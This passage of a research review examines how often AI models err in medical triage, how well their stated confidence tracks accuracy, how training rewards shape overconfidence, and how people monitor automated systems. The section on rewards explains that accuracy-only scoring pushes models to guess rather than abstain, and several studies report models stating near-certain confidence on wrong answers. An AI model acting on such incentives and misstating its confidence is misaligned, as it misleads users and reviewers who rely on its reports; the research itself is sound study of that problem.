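The evidence on rare diseases is thinner. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 studies on AI and tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment. AI recommendations matched the boards' decisions more often for common cancers with detailed guidelines, such as breast and colon cancer, than for rare ones such as sarcoma. In one study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, the AI and the board agreed in 70% of cases overall but less often for patients aged 70 or over. The lower agreement for older patients probably reflects the difficulty of weighing frailty and other illnesses, since older cancer patients are not rare. Liu and colleagues also warn that agreement is not the same as correctness, because a board can be wrong or can have information about the patient that the AI lacks. Their review does not establish whether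 the gap between common and rare cancers grows as models improve.

### Medical urgency

None of these tests measures harm. They count a wrong founding year as much as any other error, and few benchmarks weight errors by their consequences. Tests of medical triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, come closer because they separate emergencies from minor complaints. Recommending less urgent care than the patient needs is called "under-triage", and recommending more urgent care than needed is called "over-triage".

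In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 at each of three levels of risk. Respiratory physicians judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable without knowing which chatbot had written it.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
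|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, low risk | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Unacceptable answers, moderate risk | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Unacceptable answers, high risk | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| High-risk share of unacceptable answers | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Major safety errors, all questions | 5 | 9 | 15 |

This is a mild version of the pattern in the worked example. The most accurate chatbot did best at every level of risk, but its advantage was proportionally smaller on high-risk questions, so these made up a larger share of its failures. The numbers are small enough that the difference in shares could be chance. The shares also depend on the mix of questions. If one question in 20 were high-risk and the rest low-risk, high-risk questions would make up 22% of ChatGPT-5.5's failures and 16% of Grok 4.1's.

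The major safety errors show the opposite pattern. ChatGPT-5.5 made 5 major safety errors and gave 18 unacceptable answers, while Grok 4.1 made 15 and gave 39, so if anything the better chatbot's failures were less often dangerous. An error on a high-risk question can be minor, so the question's risk level is an imperfect measure of harm. The comparison is also between different companies' products rather than older and newer versions of the same model.

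In other tests, chatbots were right most often about emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots recognised 94% of the emergencies but only 20% of the cases that called for an assessment within a week. Of their 786 errors, 763 rated the case as more urgent than it was. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), the six models also generally recognised emergencies well, and more often confused cases for routine appointments with cases for observation at home.

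Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared older and newer chatbots from the same family. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of emergencies recognised fell by 3.6 points. The newer model over-triaged 29 fewer patients and missed one more emergency, so it is safer only if a missed emergency does less than 29 times as much harm as an over-triage. A single case may well be chance, and the other families did not show the same pattern. The newer Grok improved on both measures, while the newer Claude Sonnet was less accurate overall but recognised two more emergencies.

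Across the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which plausibly explains why such trades occur. A developer can raise accuracy on a test like this by making a cautious chatbot less cautious, at the risk of missing some emergencies. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026) shows this on a small scale, using the same models with different instructions. A prompt based on how people reason in practice raised accuracy on cases suitable for self-care from 13% to 30%, while accuracy on emergencies fell from 100% to 98%. The test included only two emergency cases, so the size of that drop means little. But this is the clearest way that higher accuracy could make errors more harmful, because changing the threshold for advising urgent care can raise accuracy without making the model any better at telling cases apart.

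In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases, each in 16 variants. Among cases with a single correct answer, the tool was right about 93% of those that needed a doctor within weeks, but it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. The emergency figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses were asthma attacks. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool missed none in 128 responses. Rarity doesn't explain the misses well, since asthma is far more common than aortic dissection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

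The measured rate of under-triage depends heavily on how researchers word the cases and what form of answer they require. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six leading models the same four emergency cases. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. With the cases rewritten in a patient's own words, the rate was 50% when the models answered freely and 21% when they had to reply with a single letter. The free answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The scoring counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency. Comparing under-triage rates between models therefore reveals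 little unless the answer format stays the same.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to notice

The tests above measure models rather than readers, so they offer only indirect evidence of how well people spot the remaining errors. Researchers could test this directly by showing people errors from a weaker and a stronger model and comparing how many they find.

Some errors give readers little sign that anything is wrong. In Bojie Li's test, models got 37% to 47% of questions about founding years wrong, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals, and a wrong year looks just like a right one. In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the warning sign and then played it down, which can make a wrong answer look carefully considered. In the psychiatric test, stated confidence did not help distinguish errors, because all 23 missed emergencies came with a high confidence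 rating, as did 96% of all rated answers. These results do not show that errors become harder to notice as accuracy rises.

A user might check an answer by asking the same question again in a new conversation. Xiao and colleagues did this for every question, and ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically different advice the second time for 9 questions, compared with 23 for Grok 4.1. Asking twice could therefore have exposed at most half of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable first answers and at most 59% of Grok 4.1's 39. The better model was more consistent, including in some of its mistakes, so asking twice is a somewhat weaker check on it, though the difference is small and both percentages are upper limits.

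When an AI says it doesn't know, the user can see that it has failed to answer. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions, while larger and more instructable ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human reviewers frequently overlooked. Some later models have reversed this trend. When GPT-4.1 failed on the obscure questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98% to 99% of the time. The figure was 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5 and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models, but it was still 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models. Whether users can see a model's failures therefore depends a great deal on how its developer trained it to handle questions it can't answer. A benchmark that scores refusals the same as wrong answers won't show which kind of failure a model tends to produce.

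## Tests of models: whether stated confidence keeps up with accuracy

When a model gives a wrong answer rather than no answer, its displayed confidence may be the user's only warning. As models improve, the display stays useful only if it shows lower confidence on the answers that are still wrong. Researchers can test this without users, but they first need a confidence figure, which they can get in more than one way.

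### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to fragments of text, called tokens. If the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question and assigns that letter a probability of 0.8, researchers can take 80% as its confidence. This requires no extra computation, but many companies don't reveal the probabilities, and an answer of several sentences has no single token whose probability represents confidence in the whole answer.

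Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This works with any model, but ten samples cost ten times as much as one. Scale AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, considers repeated sampling too expensive for hard reasoning problems.

The simplest method, and the closest to what users see, is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply may be a number or a phrase such as "very high", and the model generates it like any other text.

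Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely for the same answer. Agreement between samples measures consistency, so a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it ten times and score 100%. When models state their confidence as a number, they often give round figures, as people do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports that in one test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

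Token probabilities are misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", the model is almost certain to answer C, however weak the argument. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found this in small Qwen3 models, where most final answers had a probability close to 1, whether they were right or wrong.

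Even when a model answers without written reasoning, researchers have to decide which tokens to count. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Jais, a model built for Arabic that often answers with an Arabic letter. On Arabic questions, the Latin letters A, B, C and so on received only 48% of the probability. Counting the Arabic letters as well raised the total to 93% and changed Jais's top answer on 35% of the questions, though its accuracy hardly changed.

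Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three methods of estimating confidence to the same written reasoning. One used the model's internal states, one used token probabilities, and one resampled each step to see whether it came out the same. QwQ-32B appeared more confident on average than a small DeepSeek-R1 model when measured by internal states (81% against 73%) and by resampling (76% against 68%), but less confident when measured by token probabilities (69% against 77%). A researcher who relied on any one method could therefore misjudge which model is more confident.

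### Stated confidence changes less than accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether given answers were made up. On science trivia and a reading test, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

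These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, predicts the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. Stated confidence averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

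Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It means a model can have the right average confidence and still be overconfident on hard questions, which are likely to account for many of its remaining errors. In an earlier test, Scale AI found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was underconfident on easy school maths, although a different prompt changed the result.

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Five reasoning models and the six chat models were almost equally accurate on LifeEval, scoring 54.2% and 52.8%, while perfect guesses would have scored 56.8%. But the reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the chat models included some smaller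 and older ones.

### Calibration of recent leading models

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a live benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, covers more recent models. Each model states a confidence with each answer. The published calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It can't be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so adding it to the accuracy gives an upper limit on average confidence. The table gives this limit for models in the May 2026 results.

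| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 points | 87% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 84% |

The more accurate models have lower calibration errors, but they aren't necessarily better at judging their own answers. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error falls from 85 to 45 points as its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, and the two figures still add up to 90. Scale Labs lists accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. For 49 of them, with accuracies from 3% to 55%, the sum is between 70 and 98. This is consistent with stated confidence staying high while accuracy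 rose.

One exception is a model that answers 46.5% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of only 20 points, so its average confidence is at most 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is just as accurate but has a calibration error of 51 points. The highest-scoring model answers 54.8% correctly with an error of 39 points, which is still large for a display that users might rely on.

*Humanity's Last Exam* probably exaggerates models' overconfidence. It includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which lowered those models' accuracy without necessarily lowering their confidence. This affects newer models less. The answer key also contains mistakes. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked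 as incorrect and looks overconfident.

### What stated confidence measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence reflects how likely an answer is to be right or how willing the model is to stand by it. The model answered a question and stated its confidence, without any hint of what would follow. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

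If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. In four models without written reasoning, it was usually much better at predicting the choice. Stated numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, and its AUROC for predicting the choice was typically 0.20 higher. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and their AUROC for predicting the choice was only about 0.02 higher.

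Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The rest still predicted whether the model would give the answer, but was close to useless for telling whether the answer was right. The test was meant to address another possible explanation for the gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence cut-off, stated confidence would predict that choice very well, even if it contained only evidence about correctness. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld answers. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models.

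On the difficult MMLU-Pro questions, more than 98% of Gemma 4's confidence scores were exactly 100, although none of the four models got even half of the questions right. A user would see the same score beside nearly every answer, so the score contained almost no information.

The wording of a model's written reasoning also changes too little when accuracy falls. Gani and colleagues had another AI, whose ratings they had compared with people's, score how decisive each step sounded from 0 to 100%. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 87% on olympiad maths to 11% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but its decisiveness fell only from 75% to 55%. For the small DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy fell from 63% to 6% and decisiveness from 83% to 68%. The comparison is rough, because many steps can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. Reasoning training alone did not bring the wording closer to the models' internal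 confidence, and prompts that had helped with ordinary chat models mostly failed.

### Why a reward for accuracy encourages guessing

Developers often improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when p is only 1%.

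A guess earns the same under this reward whether the model states 1% or 99% confidence in it. The reward therefore gives a model no reason to lower its confidence when it is unsure, or to raise it, so overconfidence must come from elsewhere. It may be present before this training starts, or it may come from training on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier research in which reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, tended to favour confident responses whether or not they were correct.

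A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing unprofitable. Kalai and colleagues proposed one that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The developer chooses a threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

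| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average reward if p = 60% | Average reward if p = 80% | Average reward if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. If the net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, about half of the extra answers were right. Those answers would then be worth having if the threshold were well below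 50%, but would do far more harm than good if it were 90%.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A threshold tells a model when to abstain, but the user of an answer still doesn't know whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%. To train a model to state a useful number c, developers can base the reward on the Brier score. In a scheme that Damani and colleagues proposed, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². The average reward is

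p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)²

The term (c − p)² is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero when c equals p. The term p² rises with the chance of being right, so greater accuracy still raises the score. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

This reward is closely related to the abstention penalty. Suppose an examiner asks for the confidence c first and then draws the threshold t at random. The answer counts if c is above t; otherwise, the model is treated as abstaining. If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, the average reward equals the Brier-type reward above. Stating the true probability is best because the answer then counts at exactly the thresholds where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Tan and colleagues prove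 that every smooth reward that never gives a model a reason to misstate its confidence or get answers wrong on purpose can be written as an average over random thresholds, possibly with a fixed bonus for right answers.

The reward for accuracy has to be large enough. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that correctly states its probability p of being right scores −p × (1 − p) on average. This is zero, the highest possible score, whether the model is always right or always wrong, so it can do perfectly by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

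Counting the Brier term twice causes a milder form of the same problem. An honest model then earns p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so on those questions it does better to give up and state 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about sets of documents, after randomly removing some of the documents.

| Accuracy after training | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
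|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some of the model's answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user might want when the model can't answer a question. But this reward led the model to give up on many questions it could have answered.

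### What training does in practice

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, before and after this tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while the expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that products use added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. Together, the two changes raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.9% and the expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22.

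This comes close to a clean before-and-after test of the claim about training. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma 3 model but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama 3.1 model, and in all three families it rose less in the larger model. These figures come from token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for a percentage instead, calibration was already poor before instruction tuning and became worse in all six models. Instruction tuning also changes far more than accuracy, so the results don't show that greater accuracy made calibration worse.

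Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness gives a different result. Yaldiz and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples and tested them on tasks that included common-sense questions.

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 67.5% | 0.30 |
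| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.07 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 80.5% | 0.17 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.06 |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.15 |

In this experiment, reinforcement learning gave the larger gain in accuracy. The models remained very overconfident, but no more than before. Their calibration error fell slightly because their stated confidence stayed near 100% while their accuracy rose.

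Supervised fine-tuning has an advantage partly because the models it trains answer immediately, so the probability of the answer token can still reflect uncertainty. Models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning first, and that reasoning determines the final token. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question and found hardly any reasoning that ended in well-calibrated probabilities, so reinforcement learning had nothing better to reward.

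The exact reward also affects whether a model errs towards too much or too little confidence. Tan and colleagues tested eight rewards under which a model never does worse by stating its confidence honestly. One rewards only correctness and doesn't penalize misstated confidence. The other seven differ in how much they penalize small errors in either direction. When the true chance of being correct is 60%, some penalize stating 70% less than stating 50%, others do the opposite, and the Brier-type reward penalizes both equally.

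Models tended to err in the direction the reward penalised less. In theory the penalties should not have this effect, because the best strategy is always for models to state their true confidence, but in practice they don't find that strategy exactly. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and models generally became less overconfident as the reward punished overconfidence more. Qwen3-4B was an exception on difficult maths, where it often failed to give its answers in the required format.

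Punishing confident errors heavily can also reduce accuracy. Under the most cautious reward, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with just under 1 point under the Brier-type reward. The cautious reward lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the easy questions in one set of maths problems from 53% to 33%. It did little harm on the other question sets, so the model may have had difficulty learning from it.

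### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Training can in principle improve accuracy and calibration together, because the Brier-type reward increases with both. Tan and colleagues found that this reward kept accuracy within about two percentage points of the level reached by training for correctness alone, and left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated on a large set of maths problems. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term to reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probability of the final answer token. This preserved the gain in accuracy and reduced the expected calibration error by up to nine points.

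Supervised fine-tuning improved both accuracy and calibration. On a task of recognising unsafe requests, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74% to 88% and cut its calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05. These results show that the trade-off between the two is avoidable in principle. However, the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how well the methods work in the largest models.

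Developers can also repair calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a single number, T, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With T = 8.7, a 99-to-1 split between two options becomes 63 to 37. The option with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers need a set of questions with known answers to choose T.

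Mariya applied this method to Jais and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on medical exam questions. Before scaling, Qwen averaged 95% confidence on the English questions but answered 56% of them correctly.

| | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
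| Jais, Arabic | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. It did not change Mariya's AUROC, which is based on the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two options, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves their order unchanged. On Arabic questions, Jais's confidence after scaling was close to its overall accuracy of 31% for nearly every answer. These confidences are well calibrated, but a user can learn almost nothing from them about which answers to check.

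Qwen's ranking was much more useful. If it answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. The ranking was the same before scaling, but 69% of the answers then had more than 99% confidence, so a user who saw only whole percentages could not have made much use of it.

A related method, conformal prediction, shows the lack of information by having the model give a set of options large enough to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For Jais on Arabic questions, the set had to include 89% of the options on average, compared with 90% if the options were picked at random.

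One temperature may not suit every task. The best value for Qwen was 8.7 on the English questions and 10.9 on the Arabic ones. Neither would work for LifeEval, where the models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Their stated confidence needed spreading out, but a high temperature pulls all probabilities closer together.

Another repair changes only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's suggestion. The difference averaged 18 points when models stated their confidence as a percentage. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence lowered the expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. Accuracy is unaffected because the model has already answered.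 But if confidence falls by a similar amount on right and wrong answers, this repair has the same limitation as temperature scaling.

### How much of a model's work people still have to check

Stated confidence can save work even when it separates right from wrong answers only moderately well. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund, checking names against a list and summarising a long filing. Ahuja calculated how many items a person would have to check, starting with those given the lowest confidence, to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. The calculation assumed that every check finds any error present.

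| | Plain | With sources and confidence | With an added self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Average AUROC | none | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of output to review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Cases within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

The share of items that needed review fell from 100% to 49% once the models had to cite their sources, state their confidence and decline to answer when a document didn't contain the answer. Ahuja set the cut-off for review on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a company would after a pilot project. In 3 of 20 combinations of model and task, more than 1% of the items were still wrong after review.

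The figure of 100% is based on Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer with no confidence figures has to check everything. But only 3.8% of the plain output was wrong, so checking 74% of it at random would leave errors in about 1% of all items. The output with confidence figures contained slightly more errors, so random checks would have to cover 81% of it to reach the same level. On these pooled numbers, stated confidence still considerably reduced the share of items that needed checking, from 81% to 49%. Part of this reduction may be due to tasks that the models did almost perfectly, including every field they extracted from fund documents.

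Having the model check its own work reduced the review share a little further, to 44%. It took more than twice as long as the plain version and did not improve accuracy. Ahuja concludes that only this version fails to hold the error limit, but it held the limit in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 17, a difference of one case.

How much stated confidence helps reviewers find errors depends on the task. When the models summarised real filings, 96.4% of the items were correct, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.52. A reviewer who started with the least confident items would find the errors hardly any faster than one who picked items at random.

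## Experiments that vary how often the AI is right

Ahuja's review figures hold only if reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. Real reviewers miss some errors, and they may miss a larger share as the AI improves. To test this, researchers give different groups AI systems that vary in accuracy and count the errors each group misses.

### Flight simulators

The oldest of these experiments come from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.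 After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose system switched.

This result suggests that people watch a system less closely when its performance never changes. It is more about constancy than accuracy, because some of the constant systems were unreliable. The effect also depended on participants having other work to do, which people who use AI to save time usually have. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed.

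Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew by hand while monitoring a simulated aviation display. One of the two studies tested whether they could detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and participants monitored highly reliable systems less well as they gained experience with them. They also monitored less well when the monitoring task was more demanding.

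Participants trusted the more reliable systems more, and those who reported more trust monitored less well. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but people who overlook failures also have more reason to trust a system.

### A search task with a simulated AI

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, varied accuracy over a much wider range. Online participants looked at images of ten letters on a cloudy background and said whether one was a T with a centred crossbar. The other letters looked similar but had off-centre crossbars, like a misshapen L. A simulated AI drew a box around any letter it classified as a T.

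The AI made three kinds of error equally often. It boxed an L in an image without a T (a false alarm), left a T unmarked (a miss), or boxed an L when there was a T elsewhere in the image. Participants knew that the AI was not always right, but nobody told them whether their own answers were correct. This experiment had 216 participants, 208 after exclusions. Each saw 120 images at one level of AI accuracy. A separate group did the task without AI.

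| AI accuracy | AI errors in 120 images | Participants' accuracy | Participants' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 80% | 24 |
| 50% | 60 | 87% | 16 |
| 60% | 48 | 88% | 14 |
| 70% | 36 | 91% | 11 |
| 80% | 24 | 93% | 8 |
| 90% | 12 | 96% | 5 |
| 95% | 6 | 97% | 4 |

Each increase in the AI's accuracy made participants' decisions more accurate. But from the least accurate AI to the most accurate, the AI's errors fell by 90% while participants' wrong answers fell by only about 77%, partly because participants caught a smaller share of the AI's errors.

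False alarms are quick to check because the person only has to look at the letter in the box. Participants caught nearly all of them with the 50% accurate AI but significantly fewer with the 95% accurate AI. The measurement for the 95% accurate AI is rough because each participant saw only two false alarms.

The AI's misses were harder to catch at every level of accuracy. People working without AI found about 74% of the Ts. Participants with AI found a smaller share of the Ts it left unmarked, even though they had better work records on the recruitment site than the unaided group. The lack of a mark seems to have discouraged them from searching.

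The difference in work records also makes it hard to tell how much the 50% accurate AI helped, because these participants might have scored above 80% without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which automation that was less than about 70–75% reliable could be worse than no automation.

Matzen and colleagues also asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy. Across all conditions, 98 participants guessed too low, 42 too high and 68 correctly, so undertrust was more common than overtrust. Among participants whose AI was 50% accurate, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. This is consistent with overtrust causing people to miss errors, but missing errors could again be the cause of overtrust, since people who overlook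 the AI's errors will think it makes few.

### The less clear follow-up results

A follow-up with 587 participants varied the kinds of error as well as the AI's accuracy. The table shows the share of errors that participants caught in both experiments.

| | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, false alarms | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| First experiment, misses | 66% | 67% | 52% |
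| Follow-up, false alarms when all errors were false alarms | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Follow-up, misses when all errors were misses | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Follow-up, false alarms when they were two-thirds of errors | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| Follow-up, misses when they were two-thirds of errors | 46% | 39% | 26% |

When the AI made only one kind of error, the catch rate fell as accuracy rose, but the effect was not statistically significant. Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Five participants accepted all or nearly all of the AI's false alarms when it was 70% accurate, and 11 did when it was 90% accurate.

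When two-thirds of the errors were misses, people caught significantly fewer of them at 90% accuracy than at 70%, but when two-thirds were false alarms, people caught significantly more of them at 90%. Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily noticed errors keep people alert. That may be why people did well with the 90% accurate AI, but it doesn't explain why they did worse with the 70% accurate one, which made three times as many false alarms.

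Two more experiments changed only the instructions. When participants were told simply to classify every image correctly, they found 20% to 30% of the Ts that the AI had missed, depending on the AI's accuracy. When the instructions stressed images without a T, they found 36% to 51%, probably because they searched the images without a box, where a missed T could be. A warning to watch for missed Ts had no clear effect (30% to 32%). A general warning about AI errors helped people catch more errors of both kinds than the simple instruction did.

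In these two experiments, the AI's accuracy had no significant effect on how many misses people caught, and they caught more false alarms at 90% accuracy than at one of the lower levels. Who does the checking can evidently matter more than whether the AI is 70% or 90% accurate. With the same images and the simple instruction, participants caught 33% to 55% of false alarms, compared with 89% to 97% in the first experiment, which had recruited only workers with a special qualification.

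### The prevalence effect

Even without AI, people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

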